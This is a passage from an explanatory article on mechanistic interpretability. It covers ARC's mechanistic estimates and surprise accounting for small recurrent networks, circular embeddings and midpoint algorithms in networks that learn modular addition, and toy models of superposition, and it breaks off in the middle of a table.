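which is very close to the rate that ARC measured.

The same errors can be described in the pre-activation plane. In the made-up network, z1 + z2 equals |x0| at the second step, so the network folds the input plane along the axis x0 = 0, and both halves land on the same side of the line z2 = −z1. The pairs (1, 1.5) and (−1, −0.5) both land on (1, 0), which is harmless because the second number is larger by 0.5 in each. Equal pairs land on the ray z1 = z2 in the first quadrant, where the ReLU changes nothing, and the readout's decision boundary lies along this ray. In the trained network, the positive and negative equal pairs may land on slightly different rays, but the readout has only one boundary to fit both.

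### Accuracy as a test of understanding

ARC calls this kind of calculation a mechanistic estimate. It deduces the accuracy from the structure of the network, whereas sampling means running the network on random inputs and assuming that it performs similarly on the rest. A mechanistic estimate can still be poor. For example, 10% is a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy of a network that chooses among ten positions, and it requires no analysis.

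Sampling and mechanistic estimation differ most clearly when an estimator has no useful information about a network. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a network with n yes/no inputs whose average output seems to be 0 from a crude look at the weights. If the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs we try, sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, counting only the 100 cases it has checked, because it has found no structural reason to expect the same output on other inputs. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that there is a short explanation of why, and that the estimator needs it to get the right answer.

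A mechanistic estimate can be judged by comparing its average squared error with that of sampling for the same amount of computation. For M(2, 2), a handful of operations gives the network's accuracy to within 1 part in 13,000, and sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to do as well. ARC conjectures that a suitable estimator can at least match sampling for every network if the estimator is given an explanation not much longer than the network's parameters. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. The full version requires the estimator to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply state the answer.

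ARC's practical interest is in rare events. Suppose a dangerous output requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million probability. The probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so detecting the output by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from June 2024, describes how Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer that finds the largest of several numbers. Checking every input gave the best bound but the longest proof. Shorter proofs gave weaker bounds, because a proof must allow for the worst possible interaction between parts of the network, even when the parts hardly affect each other. In a mechanistic estimate, one can assume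 that the parts don't interact until someone finds evidence that they do. ARC's estimate for the same transformer was much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were. However, such an estimate can be wrong, and new evidence about the network can overturn it.

ARC doesn't require that people understand the explanation. It expects explanations of large networks to be long formal objects that only an algorithm can use. Its test is therefore quite different from the standards in the previous section, and ARC doubts that "interpretability" is the right word for what it does. If two different explanations give equally good estimates for the same effort, both pass.

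### Counting surprise

The other way to judge an estimate is surprise accounting, which ARC introduced in the 2024 article. It measures in bits how surprising a network's behaviour remains once we have an explanation. The total has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first part counts the facts about the network that the explanation relies on and that could have been otherwise. Checking that a weight is positive, for example, adds one bit, because it could equally have been negative. The second part measures how unlikely the behaviour would still be if we knew only the explanation.

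ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes/no inputs, which outputs "true" for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each output could have been true or false, so the surprise is 256 bits. Noting that the last gate is an OR takes one bit and reduces the surprise, because an OR of random inputs is true three-quarters of the time. The total is then 1 + 256·log₂(4/3), or about 107 bits. The bottom half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the top half. Checking this takes 23 bits, including the one for the OR gate, and leaves no surprise, because the OR of any statement and its negation is always true.

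Surprise accounting also gives a criterion for when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC compares the total surprise with the number of bits of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation, and ARC calls this a full understanding. By this standard, even a lookup table can be a good explanation if the network has memorised its answers and nothing shorter accounts for them.

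For M(2, 2), the calculation of the error rate is almost exact, so nearly all the surprise comes from the explanation:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten parameters | 10 |
| Whether each weight in W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger on each of the four pieces with one active neuron | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ on each of the two middle pieces | 22 |
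| Total | 40 |

The last check adds the most bits, because two unrelated numbers would agree this closely only about once in 2¹¹ tries, and two such matches are needed. The total may be slightly too high, because on a piece with one active neuron, the ratio a0/a1 is the size of one weight in W_hh, so the third check follows from the second and 36 bits would be enough.

ARC concludes that it has fully understood M(2, 2), because training plausibly needed about as many bits of optimisation to make the coefficients so nearly equal. Nobody has measured how many bits it needed, so this part of the argument is an informed guess. The account of how the network works doesn't depend on that guess.

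### Why checking every piece stops working

The analysis of M(2, 2) examined the pieces of the input plane one by one. A network that reads more numbers has far more pieces, because its neurons can switch on or off again at each step. With weights in the ranges that ARC found, the first number splits the inputs into two pieces, and every later number splits each piece into three: one where only the first neuron is active, one where both are, and one where only the second is. Two neurons with these weights would therefore produce 2 · 3⁹ = 39,366 pieces after reading ten numbers.

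That network would have only 26 parameters, which take up 832 bits at 32 bits each. An explanation that checks a single yes/no fact on every piece would take 39,366 bits. Training can't have put more information into the weights than they can hold, so this explanation is far too long to count as a full understanding. It would also take too much computation to compete with sampling. The number of regions is a common measure of what a deep network can represent, and the length and computation of an explanation that goes through them one by one grow with that number.

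ARC already faced this problem with M(4, 3), a network with four neurons and 32 parameters that reads three numbers and finds the second-largest 98.5% of the time. ARC's researchers noticed that parts of the network were approximately symmetric, so they could analyse one part and apply the result to several others. They produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, which exploit different symmetries and so require different amounts of computation.

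A single estimate could be close by luck, so the researchers added noise to the weights and averaged the squared error over many altered versions of the network. The method roughly matched sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands M(4, 3), but is less sure of this than it was for M(2, 2). The analysis also led to a hand-built network that is right 99.99% of the time, which is good evidence that the researchers had found the main mechanism.

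### Neurons that remember the largest number so far

M(16, 10) takes ten numbers as input and has 16 neurons and 432 parameters. It is right 95.3% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. It has far too many pieces to check, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable function.

Neurons 2 and 4 depend almost entirely on each other and on the input. After rescaling, their approximate updates for a new number x are

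new n2 = ReLU(n2 + n4) and new n4 = ReLU(x − n2 − n4)

The sum n2 + n4 is the largest number so far, or zero if all of them were negative. Call this sum m, and let x be the next number. The new n2 is m. The new n4 is the amount by which x exceeds m, or zero if it doesn't, because the ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs. Their new sum is therefore the larger of m and x.

Three more neurons build on this pair:

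new n7 = ReLU(n2 + n4 − x)

new n6 = ReLU(n2 − x)

new n1 = ReLU(n2 + n4 + n6 − n7 − x)

Neuron 7 measures how far x falls short of the largest number so far. Neurons 6 and 1 make the same comparison but leave out one earlier number. For neuron 6, this is the number just before x, and for neuron 1 it is the one before that. If the network reads 0.9, 1.4, 0.6 and 0.7, these idealised formulas give:

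| Number read | n2 | n4 | n7 | n6 | n1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

In the last row, neuron 7 shows that the largest number is 0.7 above the current one, so the largest is 1.4. Neuron 1 leaves out 1.4 and shows that the largest of the rest is only 0.2 above the current number, so the second-largest is 0.9. Such neurons are useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest.

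ARC extended the idea by hand to a 22-neuron network, which computes the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn and is right 99% of the time. But this network has six more neurons than the trained one, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to it. The five neurons described here have few strong connections, while most of the other eleven have many. The formulas are also approximate, and their errors grow for neurons that depend on several others. So ARC knows a good way to solve the task and knows that some neurons do part of it, but it can't yet calculate the figure of 95.3% from the weights.

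Part of the problem is that recognising what a neuron does is not enough to predict how often the network fails. The formulas describe what happens when the mechanism works, but the missing 4.7% depends on the approximation errors and the densely connected neurons, which the description leaves out.

### What other people found in the network

ARC set a public challenge to find a mechanistic method that estimates the accuracy of M(16, 10) as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. Two readers posted analyses in the discussion of ARC's article. One studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that, at each step, their contributions were close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depended on how long ago the largest had appeared. This formula accounted for 99.2% of the variance overall, but only about 95% for some subsets of the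 data. The reader only partly understood how the network's weights produce this pattern, and had not worked out how the network tracks positions.

When Martin Keane set every number except the largest two to zero, the network was right every time, which suggests that its usual errors come from interference by the other eight. Removing almost any neuron sharply reduced the network's accuracy, so the eleven neurons that ARC's formulas leave out also contribute to it.

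Keane also found that the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads more numbers, and that the readout converts the angle reached into a position. The state is nearly the same whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. The network distinguishes these cases with a smaller shift, about a quarter of the size of the main spiral, that raises the logit of one position and lowers that of the other.

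Someone replied asking Keane to turn this into an estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights rather than observing them. Keane then found that after a large input, the set of active neurons settles into a fairly stable sequence. Given that sequence, each later step is linear, so the steps combine into a single matrix. He needs a separate matrix for each ordered pair of positions, or 90 for ten numbers, which is far fewer than the number of linear regions. When the largest number comes first, three directions account for 94–98% of the variance in the logits. In the other order, a single direction accounts for 87–93%.

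This is progress in understanding how the network represents positions, and it suggests that most of the linear regions may not matter individually. But the network makes no errors on the simplified inputs. An estimate of its accuracy has to cover lists with all ten numbers present, and Keane's matrices don't yet do this.

### Progress on networks with random weights

ARC's later results concern untrained networks. Its interim update, *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, describes methods that are competitive with sampling on several random mathematical problems. One problem is to estimate how often a random point satisfies every inequality in a list of random linear inequalities, which resembles estimating how often a given set of neurons is active together.

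In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a clearer success. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is an ordinary network of successive layers, each with its own weights. The task was to estimate its average output on normally distributed inputs. ARC's method starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates how each layer changes it, tracking the means, the variances and some of the correlations among several neurons, without running the network on any input.

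For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions were more accurate than sampling across a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation. They did even better on rare events. Computation here is measured in arithmetic operations, and the method often took longer to run than sampling because ARC had not optimised the code for its hardware.

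M(16, 10) has only 16 neurons, while the theory for these networks is about wide layers. It is also recurrent, and ARC expects recurrent networks to be much harder, even with random weights, because reusing the same weights at every step makes complicated structure far more likely to arise by chance. The most important difference is that M(16, 10) is trained. The method assumes that complicated correlations among many neurons are small, and training can make particular ones large. ARC hopes to record which correlations matter and update the record at each training step, but it has not yet shown how.

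ARC has started a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve the methods for random networks. The later rounds have a total prize pool of at least $100,000. AIcrowd says that ARC's current methods break down as networks get deeper, and calls trained networks the "ultimate goal, and remarkably hard".

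## Adding two numbers on a circle

In modular addition, the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. Clocks use p = 12, so seven hours after eight o'clock is three o'clock, because 15 leaves a remainder of 3. The network receives each number from 0 to p − 1 as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 3 comes between 2 and 4.

During training, a network learns a vector, called an embedding, for each symbol, and these vectors often form circles. On a circle of frequency k, symbol a is at the angle ωa, where ω = 2πk/p, so its coordinates are (cos ωa, sin ωa). For p = 12, successive numbers are 30 degrees apart when k = 1, as on a clock face, and 150 degrees apart when k = 5. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies, each in its own plane.

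### The midpoint of two symbols

A simple way to combine two embeddings is to average them. If two points on a circle of radius 1 are at angles α and β, their midpoint is

cos((α − β)/2) · (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2))

The first factor is a signed length that depends only on the difference between the angles. The second is a direction that depends only on their sum. All pairs with the same answer therefore lie on one line through the centre. Four pairs for p = 12 and k = 1 show this:

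| Pair | Answer | Angles | Length and direction | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3 | 30°, 60° | 0.97 at 45° | (0.68, 0.68) |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 0°, 90° | 0.71 at 45° | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (7, 8) | 3 | 210°, 240° | 0.97 at 225° | (−0.68, −0.68) |
| (5, 11) | 4 | 150°, 330° | 0 | (0, 0) |

The midpoints of the first three pairs lie on the same line, but the midpoint of (7, 8) is on the other side of the centre because its sum is 15 rather than 3, and adding 12 to the sum turns the midpoint's direction by 180 degrees. The symbols 5 and 11 are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, where the lines for all twelve answers cross. Each even answer has one such pair, and all six pairs have the same midpoint, so this circle's midpoints can't distinguish them.

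The network needs a nonlinearity to give the same answer for midpoints on opposite sides of the circle's center. The pairs (4, 5) and (10, 11) both have the answer 9, and their midpoints are (−0.68, 0.68) and (0.68, −0.68). The pairs (1, 2) and (7, 8) both have the answer 3. The four midpoints form a square, with the two for 3 on one diagonal and the two for 9 on the other. This is exclusive-or again, so no straight line separates the two answers.

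An absolute value, which two opposite ReLU neurons can compute, removes the difference between the sides. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, give an example circuit with four absolute values. If the midpoint is (x, y), it computes

A = |x| − |y| and B = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2

Both (1, 2) and (7, 8) now give (0, 0.97), and (0, 3) gives (0, 0.71). All three point to 90 degrees, the position of 3 on the circle. The circuit works because |cos t| − |sin t| is always within about 0.17 of cos 2t, so it roughly doubles the midpoint's angle and keeps its length. The logit for each possible answer c is A·cos ωc + B·sin ωc, or approximately

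|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos(ω(a + b − c))

The second factor is largest when c is the right answer. The first is small when a and b are nearly opposite, which makes all the logits close to zero. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm because the answers correspond to slices of a disc, though a plainer name is the midpoint algorithm.

Additional frequencies help with the lost pairs. Most experiments use a prime p, so no two symbols are exactly opposite, but some come close. In one network that Zhong and colleagues trained with p = 59, the three main circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two symbols that differ by 26, the first factor is only 0.03 at frequency 17, but 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44. The network adds the logits from all three circles, so it can still get the answer from the last two.

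### Multiplying the two codes

Midpoints are not the only way to combine two circular codes. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, proposed that networks use the addition formulas from trigonometry:

cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa · cos ωb − sin ωa · sin ωb

sin ω(a + b) = sin ωa · cos ωb + cos ωa · sin ωb

These give a point on the edge of the circle for every pair. For (5, 11), they give (−0.50, 0.87), which is at 120 degrees, the position of 4. The logits are cos(ω(a + b − c)), without the factor that weakens opposite pairs. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm.

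The multiplication algorithm needs products of two inputs, whereas a neuron's pre-activation is a weighted sum. But a nonlinearity can turn a sum into products. Squaring cos ωa + cos ωb gives

cos² ωa + cos² ωb + 2·cos ωa · cos ωb

The last term equals cos ω(a + b) + cos ω(a − b), so the square contains the required cosine along with some unwanted terms. We can also write the whole square as

2·cos²(ω(a − b)/2) · (1 + cos ω(a + b))

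This form shows that squaring does not help with opposite pairs. The sum cos ωa + cos ωb is twice the midpoint's horizontal coordinate, so it is zero for these pairs even before squaring. A network that adds the codes and then squares the sum therefore uses a version of the midpoint algorithm, even though its output contains a product.

### Evidence for two algorithms

Nanda and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models, with p = 113. A transformer's attention mechanism combines the vectors from different input positions, with weights that depend on the inputs. In this network, the result then went through 512 ReLU neurons. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these, but took about 10,000 passes through the training data to get nearly all the other pairs right, a delay called grokking.

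The trained network relied on five frequencies. A weighted sum of cos(ω(a + b − c)) over these five explained 95% of the variance in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance, but removing all the others slightly improved performance. This is strong evidence for the circles and the form of the output, but weaker evidence for multiplication, because Nanda and colleagues did not work out how the ReLU neurons produce cos ω(a + b) from their inputs.

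Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers with p = 59. One had ordinary attention, while the other had constant attention, which simply adds the two embeddings. They used two measures to tell the algorithms apart:

| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity: how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the two embeddings | 99% | 33% |
| Distance irrelevance: how much the correct logit still varies among pairs with the same a − b, relative to its variation overall | 0.17 | 0.85 |

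The midpoint algorithm depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so its gradients should be symmetric. Its logits should also depend on a − b, which makes distance irrelevance low. Both measures therefore suggest that the network with constant attention used midpoints. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of that network's circles, the midpoint formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits, compared with 75% for the multiplication formula. The network's accuracy was 33% with one circle and 91% with three. With three circles, the network with ordinary attention still got every pair right.

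Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention between these two extremes and found a fairly sharp switch from one pattern to the other. But they excluded networks without clearly circular embeddings. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had such embeddings, and only about 10% of the deeper ones did. Others arranged the symbols along lines or more complicated curves, which they left to analyze in detail later.

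### What a single ReLU neuron contributes

Neither of the 2023 papers explained how individual neurons double the angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, answered this for transformers with constant attention. Almost every neuron in their main network used a single frequency, with a pre-activation close to

z = cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ) = 2·cos(ω(a − b)/2) · cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)

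up to a constant factor. The angle φ is the neuron's phase. In the disc of midpoints, z is twice the coordinate along a direction that φ determines, so the neuron's activation boundary is a line through the centre. If two neurons have perpendicular directions, their pre-activation plane is simply the disc of midpoints at twice the size, perhaps rotated or mirrored.

The neuron's readout weight for answer c was close to a multiple of cos(ωc + 2φ), so the output phase was twice the input phase. The reason is easiest to see if the neuron squares z instead of applying the ReLU. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, show that such a neuron's contribution to the logit for c is proportional to

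cos²(ω(a − b)/2) · [cos(ω(a + b − c)) + 2·cos(ωc + 2φ) + cos(ω(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

The first term in the brackets is the useful one, and it is the same for every neuron. The other two depend on φ, so they can cancel across neurons. Three squaring neurons with phases of 0, 60 and 120 degrees are enough to cancel them exactly. If the output phase were not twice the input phase, the useful term would also vary with φ and could cancel.

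A ReLU neuron works similarly because ReLU(z) = ½·z + ½·|z|. When the phases are evenly spread, the contributions from ½·z cancel, and the absolute value has roughly the same effect as the square. He and colleagues tested this on a ReLU network with 512 neurons and p = 23. After training, they replaced the ReLU with other functions without changing the weights. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |z|, z² and z⁴, but fell to 4.1% with z and 3.6% with z³, about the level of random guessing. This is convincing evidence that the network uses the ReLU mainly for its absolute-value part, because the functions that worked all have a part that takes the same value at z and −z.

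Yip and colleagues describe the sum over neurons as numerical integration. With infinitely many neurons, and leaving out the factor that depends on a − b, it would become

∫ ReLU(cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔·cos(ω(a + b − c))

where φ runs over a full circle. A real network has finitely many neurons, and each acts as one rectangle in an approximation to the area under this curve. Its phase determines where the rectangle's height is measured, and the size of its weights determines the width. In the main network, which had four frequencies, the absolute-value part of the sum differed from the true integral by 3–5%.

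Yip and colleagues also used the explanation to prove an upper bound on this error from the weights, without running the network on every pair. This resembles ARC's test of an explanation, though it concerns one layer rather than the accuracy of the whole network. The proved bounds were 48–70%, far above the actual errors, but a bound below 100% still shows that the explanation captures something about the layer. The explanation fits most, but not all, of the 151 networks trained in the same way. In 100 of them, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies, and the integration error in these networks was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

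He and colleagues worked out what the full population of neurons computes when it covers all frequencies and phases evenly. With squaring neurons, the logits have a peak at the right answer and two peaks of half the height at 2a and 2b. For a = 3, b = 8 and p = 23, the main peak is at 11 and the smaller ones are at 6 and 16. These false peaks come from the factor that depends on a − b. They don't matter once the weights are large, because the conversion to probabilities then strongly favours the highest logit.

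### One algorithm or two?

Yip and colleagues noticed something odd about their main network. It had constant attention and used midpoints, yet the multiplication formula fitted its logits better (R² of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for the midpoint formula). The explanation lies in a weaker second frequency, which in most neurons was twice the main one. It adds a term to the logits proportional to

−cos(ω(a − b)) · cos(ω(a + b − c))

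When a and b are opposite, cos(ω(a − b)) is −1, so the term supports the right answer exactly when the main frequency fails. In the example with p = 12, the midpoint of 5 and 11 on the circle with k = 2 is at 300 degrees, opposite the answer, 4, which is at 120 degrees on the first circle. A negative readout weight therefore recovers the answer.

When a and b are close, the extra term lowers the logit of the right answer, but the main term is large there. If the extra term has half the strength of the main one, the combined factor in front of cos(ω(a + b − c)) is |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| − ½·cos(ω(a − b)), which always lies between 0.5 and 0.75. The logits then hardly depend on a − b, so they look like the result of multiplication. Zhong and colleagues had also found circles with doubled frequencies, but thought they mattered little to their network's final predictions.

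So a good fit to the multiplication formula, which was part of the original evidence for multiplication, does not show that a network multiplies. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, therefore grouped the neurons by frequency and examined each group's pre-activations for all pairs of inputs. They took two networks from Zhong and colleagues, one of each supposed type. In both, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance and the points formed the disc of midpoints, so the neurons in the supposedly multiplying network were also receiving midpoints.

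They found a different shape in networks that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. There the pre-activations needed four dimensions and formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one angle for each symbol. A neuron in such a network can have a different phase for each input:

z = cos(ωa + φ₁) + cos(ωb + φ₂)

The pairs that give a pre-activation near zero now depend on φ₁ − φ₂. This difference varies between neurons, so no pair gives a pre-activation near zero in all of them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026) proves that if φ₁ and φ₂ are random and each output phase is φ₁ + φ₂, the probability that a ReLU network gives the right answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that training produced the same relation between phases in a network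 with 1,024 neurons that adds modulo 15.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that constant and ordinary attention lead to the same algorithm. Across hundreds of trained networks, the phases were distributed very similarly under both kinds of attention, and neither of the measures from 2023 always distinguished them. But their results also show a substantial difference in gradient symmetricity. The distributions for the two kinds of transformer were 0.78 apart on a standard distance measure, compared with 1.35 between networks that add the embeddings and networks that receive them side by side. They also report that a few neurons in transformers with ordinary attention received a signal that already depended directly on a + b, so attention was doing a little of the multiplication. The evidence fits a shared midpoint mechanism, with some contribution from attention, better than it fits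 two separate algorithms.

The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Nanda and colleagues approximated the neurons' activations and found products of sines and cosines. Later studies approximated the first-layer pre-activations and found mostly sums. Both findings can be true of the same neuron, because applying a ReLU to a sum of sines and cosines produces products of them.

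### How many circles a network needs

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes all these solutions as versions of a single, more abstract method and compares it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. A circle in a trained network is usually less exact than a remainder, and only narrows the answer to a set of numbers that are close together on that circle. Numbers that are close on one circle are usually far apart on another, so a few circles together leave a single answer.

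According to their theorem, the number of randomly chosen frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of p. For p = 59, five frequencies give a 90% chance that the right answer's logit, which is 5, exceeds every other logit by at least 0.5. The theorem assumes logits of the multiplication form, without the factor that weakens opposite pairs. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly logarithmically with p.

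This result does not hold for every network. He and colleagues trained a network with p = 23 that used all 11 possible frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings generally use every possible frequency, while adding embeddings or another layer reduces the number to a handful. They don't know why. The number also depends on the training method. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks needed 6.7 frequencies to keep 95% of their accuracy when trained with ordinary backpropagation, and 9.3 when trained with another learning rule, DFC.

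Random starting weights largely determine which frequency a neuron ends up with. In the analysis by He and colleagues, the frequencies in a neuron grow in parallel, and the one that comes to dominate tends to be the one that starts out largest and has an output phase closest to twice its input phase. This holds for small starting weights in the networks they study, but not in general. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron trained on its own need not settle on one frequency.

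### Months and weekdays in language models

Large language models also arrange some concepts in circles. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also altered the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models answered questions that involve adding days or months, and concluded that both use such circles to calculate the answers.

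Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, reached a different conclusion about Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which month is six months after August, the model first calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. To show this, they copied part of the model's activations from one question to another at layer 18, where it combines the two inputs. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it answers such questions normally. Copying in the other direction usually made it answer 14 or, oddly, 114. The model also represented sums of 3 and 15 differently at this stage, although both correspond to March and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months.

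The addition still uses circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues traced it to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, which form groups with different periods. The same neurons handle months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Changing positions on these circles changed the answers as expected, but the researchers had to make the new signals ten times as strong as the originals, so other parts of the model probably contribute.

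The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The circle of months is present at the word "August", and changing it there could change the final answer even if the model does the addition elsewhere. At the end of the question, where the model adds, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the resulting month until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model computes the sum.

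## Storing two features on one line

Networks for modular addition spread a single number over several circles. Networks that process text or images may have the opposite problem, because they have far fewer dimensions than there are properties worth representing. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that a small network can learn to represent more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which they call superposition. They wanted to explain why many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

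Their network compresses a list of features and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature in the list x is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The vector h has fewer entries than x. Each column of W is the direction of one feature, so h is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. To recover a feature, the network takes the inner product of h with that feature's direction. Training reduces the squared error between x and the network's output x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

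Most of the earlier networks applied the ReLU to the hidden neurons and then used a linear readout. Here, h is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the network applies the ReLU only at the output. The pre-activations to plot are therefore those of the output neurons, z = Wᵀh + b.

### Two features, one number

The smallest case has two features and one hidden dimension. With W = (1, −1) and no bias, the network computes h = x1 − x2, and its outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h):

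| Features (x1, x2) | h | Pre-activations (z1, z2) | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.8) | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, −0.3) | (0.3, 0) |

The network restores the first two pairs exactly but gets the third wrong. Its two outputs are the pair of ReLUs that sum to an absolute value, but here the network keeps them separate. If at most one feature is active, the inputs lie on the two positive axes, which form an L. The first step straightens the L into a line, and the ReLU bends the line back into an L.

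Pairs with two active features lie between the arms of the L, and the first step moves them onto the same line. The pairs (0.8, 0.5), (0.5, 0.2) and (0.3, 0) all give h = 0.3, so no later calculation can distinguish them. When both features are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. This error is an example of interference, which is error in reading one feature caused by other active features with overlapping directions.

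Interference adds little error here if the features are rarely active together. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and suppose the two features are independent, so both are active with probability p². When both are active, each output is off by the smaller of the two random values, whose square averages 1/6, so the average total squared error is p²/3. If the network instead stored only x1 and always returned 0 for x2, the average squared error would be p/3. Storing both therefore reduces the error by a factor of 20 when each feature is active 5% of the time.

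Whether to store x2 also depends on its importance, because storing it makes the network worse at restoring x1. If errors in x2 count a tenth as much as errors in x1, storing both is better than storing x1 alone only when p is below about 0.18.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size with many combinations of sparsity and relative importance. The second feature was either absent, alone on the line, or opposite the first, and the changes between these outcomes looked abrupt. Tom McGrath of DeepMind then solved the case without biases exactly, in a comment published with their article. He found that some of the changes are gradual, and that a fourth outcome occurs when both features are important and often active. In this outcome, both weights are close to 1/√2, so each output is roughly the average of the two features. If both weights are exactly 1/√2 and the features are equally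 important, the average error is p/3 − p²/4, which is lower than the opposite pair's error when p is above 4/7.

### Linear and ReLU decoders

A linear decoder would do much worse with the same h. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* compares the two decoders on independent features that are either 0 or 1, using R², the fraction of a feature's variance that the decoder explains. Perfect recovery gives an R² of 1, and always guessing the average gives 0.

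The ReLU decoder is wrong only when both features are 1, which makes h = 0 and both outputs 0. Its squared error for each feature is therefore p² on average. The variance of a feature is p(1 − p), so

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

For the best linear decoder, R² is the squared correlation between x1 and h. The variance of h is 2p(1 − p), and x1 contributes half of it, so R² is ½ at any sparsity.

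| Probability that a feature is active | R² with a ReLU | Best linear R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The linear decoder fails because no straight line passes through the correct values of x1, which are usually 0, 0 and 1 when h is −1, 0 and 1. A linear map that predicts a feature's value can therefore score badly even when the network represents the feature almost perfectly. A linear classifier does better in this example because it applies a threshold. The rule "x1 is on if h is above ½" is wrong only when both features are on.

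The same difference appears in the loss of larger networks. In a linear network, an active feature causes an error in every output whose direction has a nonzero inner product with its own, whether positive or negative. Elhage and colleagues note that such a network never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions. With a ReLU and only one active feature, negative interference adds no error, because the correct output is 0 and the ReLU sets the negative pre-activation to 0. As features become sparser, inputs with several active features become rare, so the loss depends mostly on inputs with one active feature, where only positive interference causes errors in the other outputs.

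### Three, four and five features in a plane

With two hidden dimensions, three features can point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each pair of directions has an inner product of −½, so a single active feature causes only negative interference and the network reconstructs it exactly. Four features can form two opposite pairs at right angles to each other, again with no positive interference. Adding a fifth feature makes some positive interference unavoidable.

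Suppose the five directions have length 1 and point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with an inner product of cos 72° = 0.31. The other pairs are 144 degrees apart, with an inner product of −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the five outputs are:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
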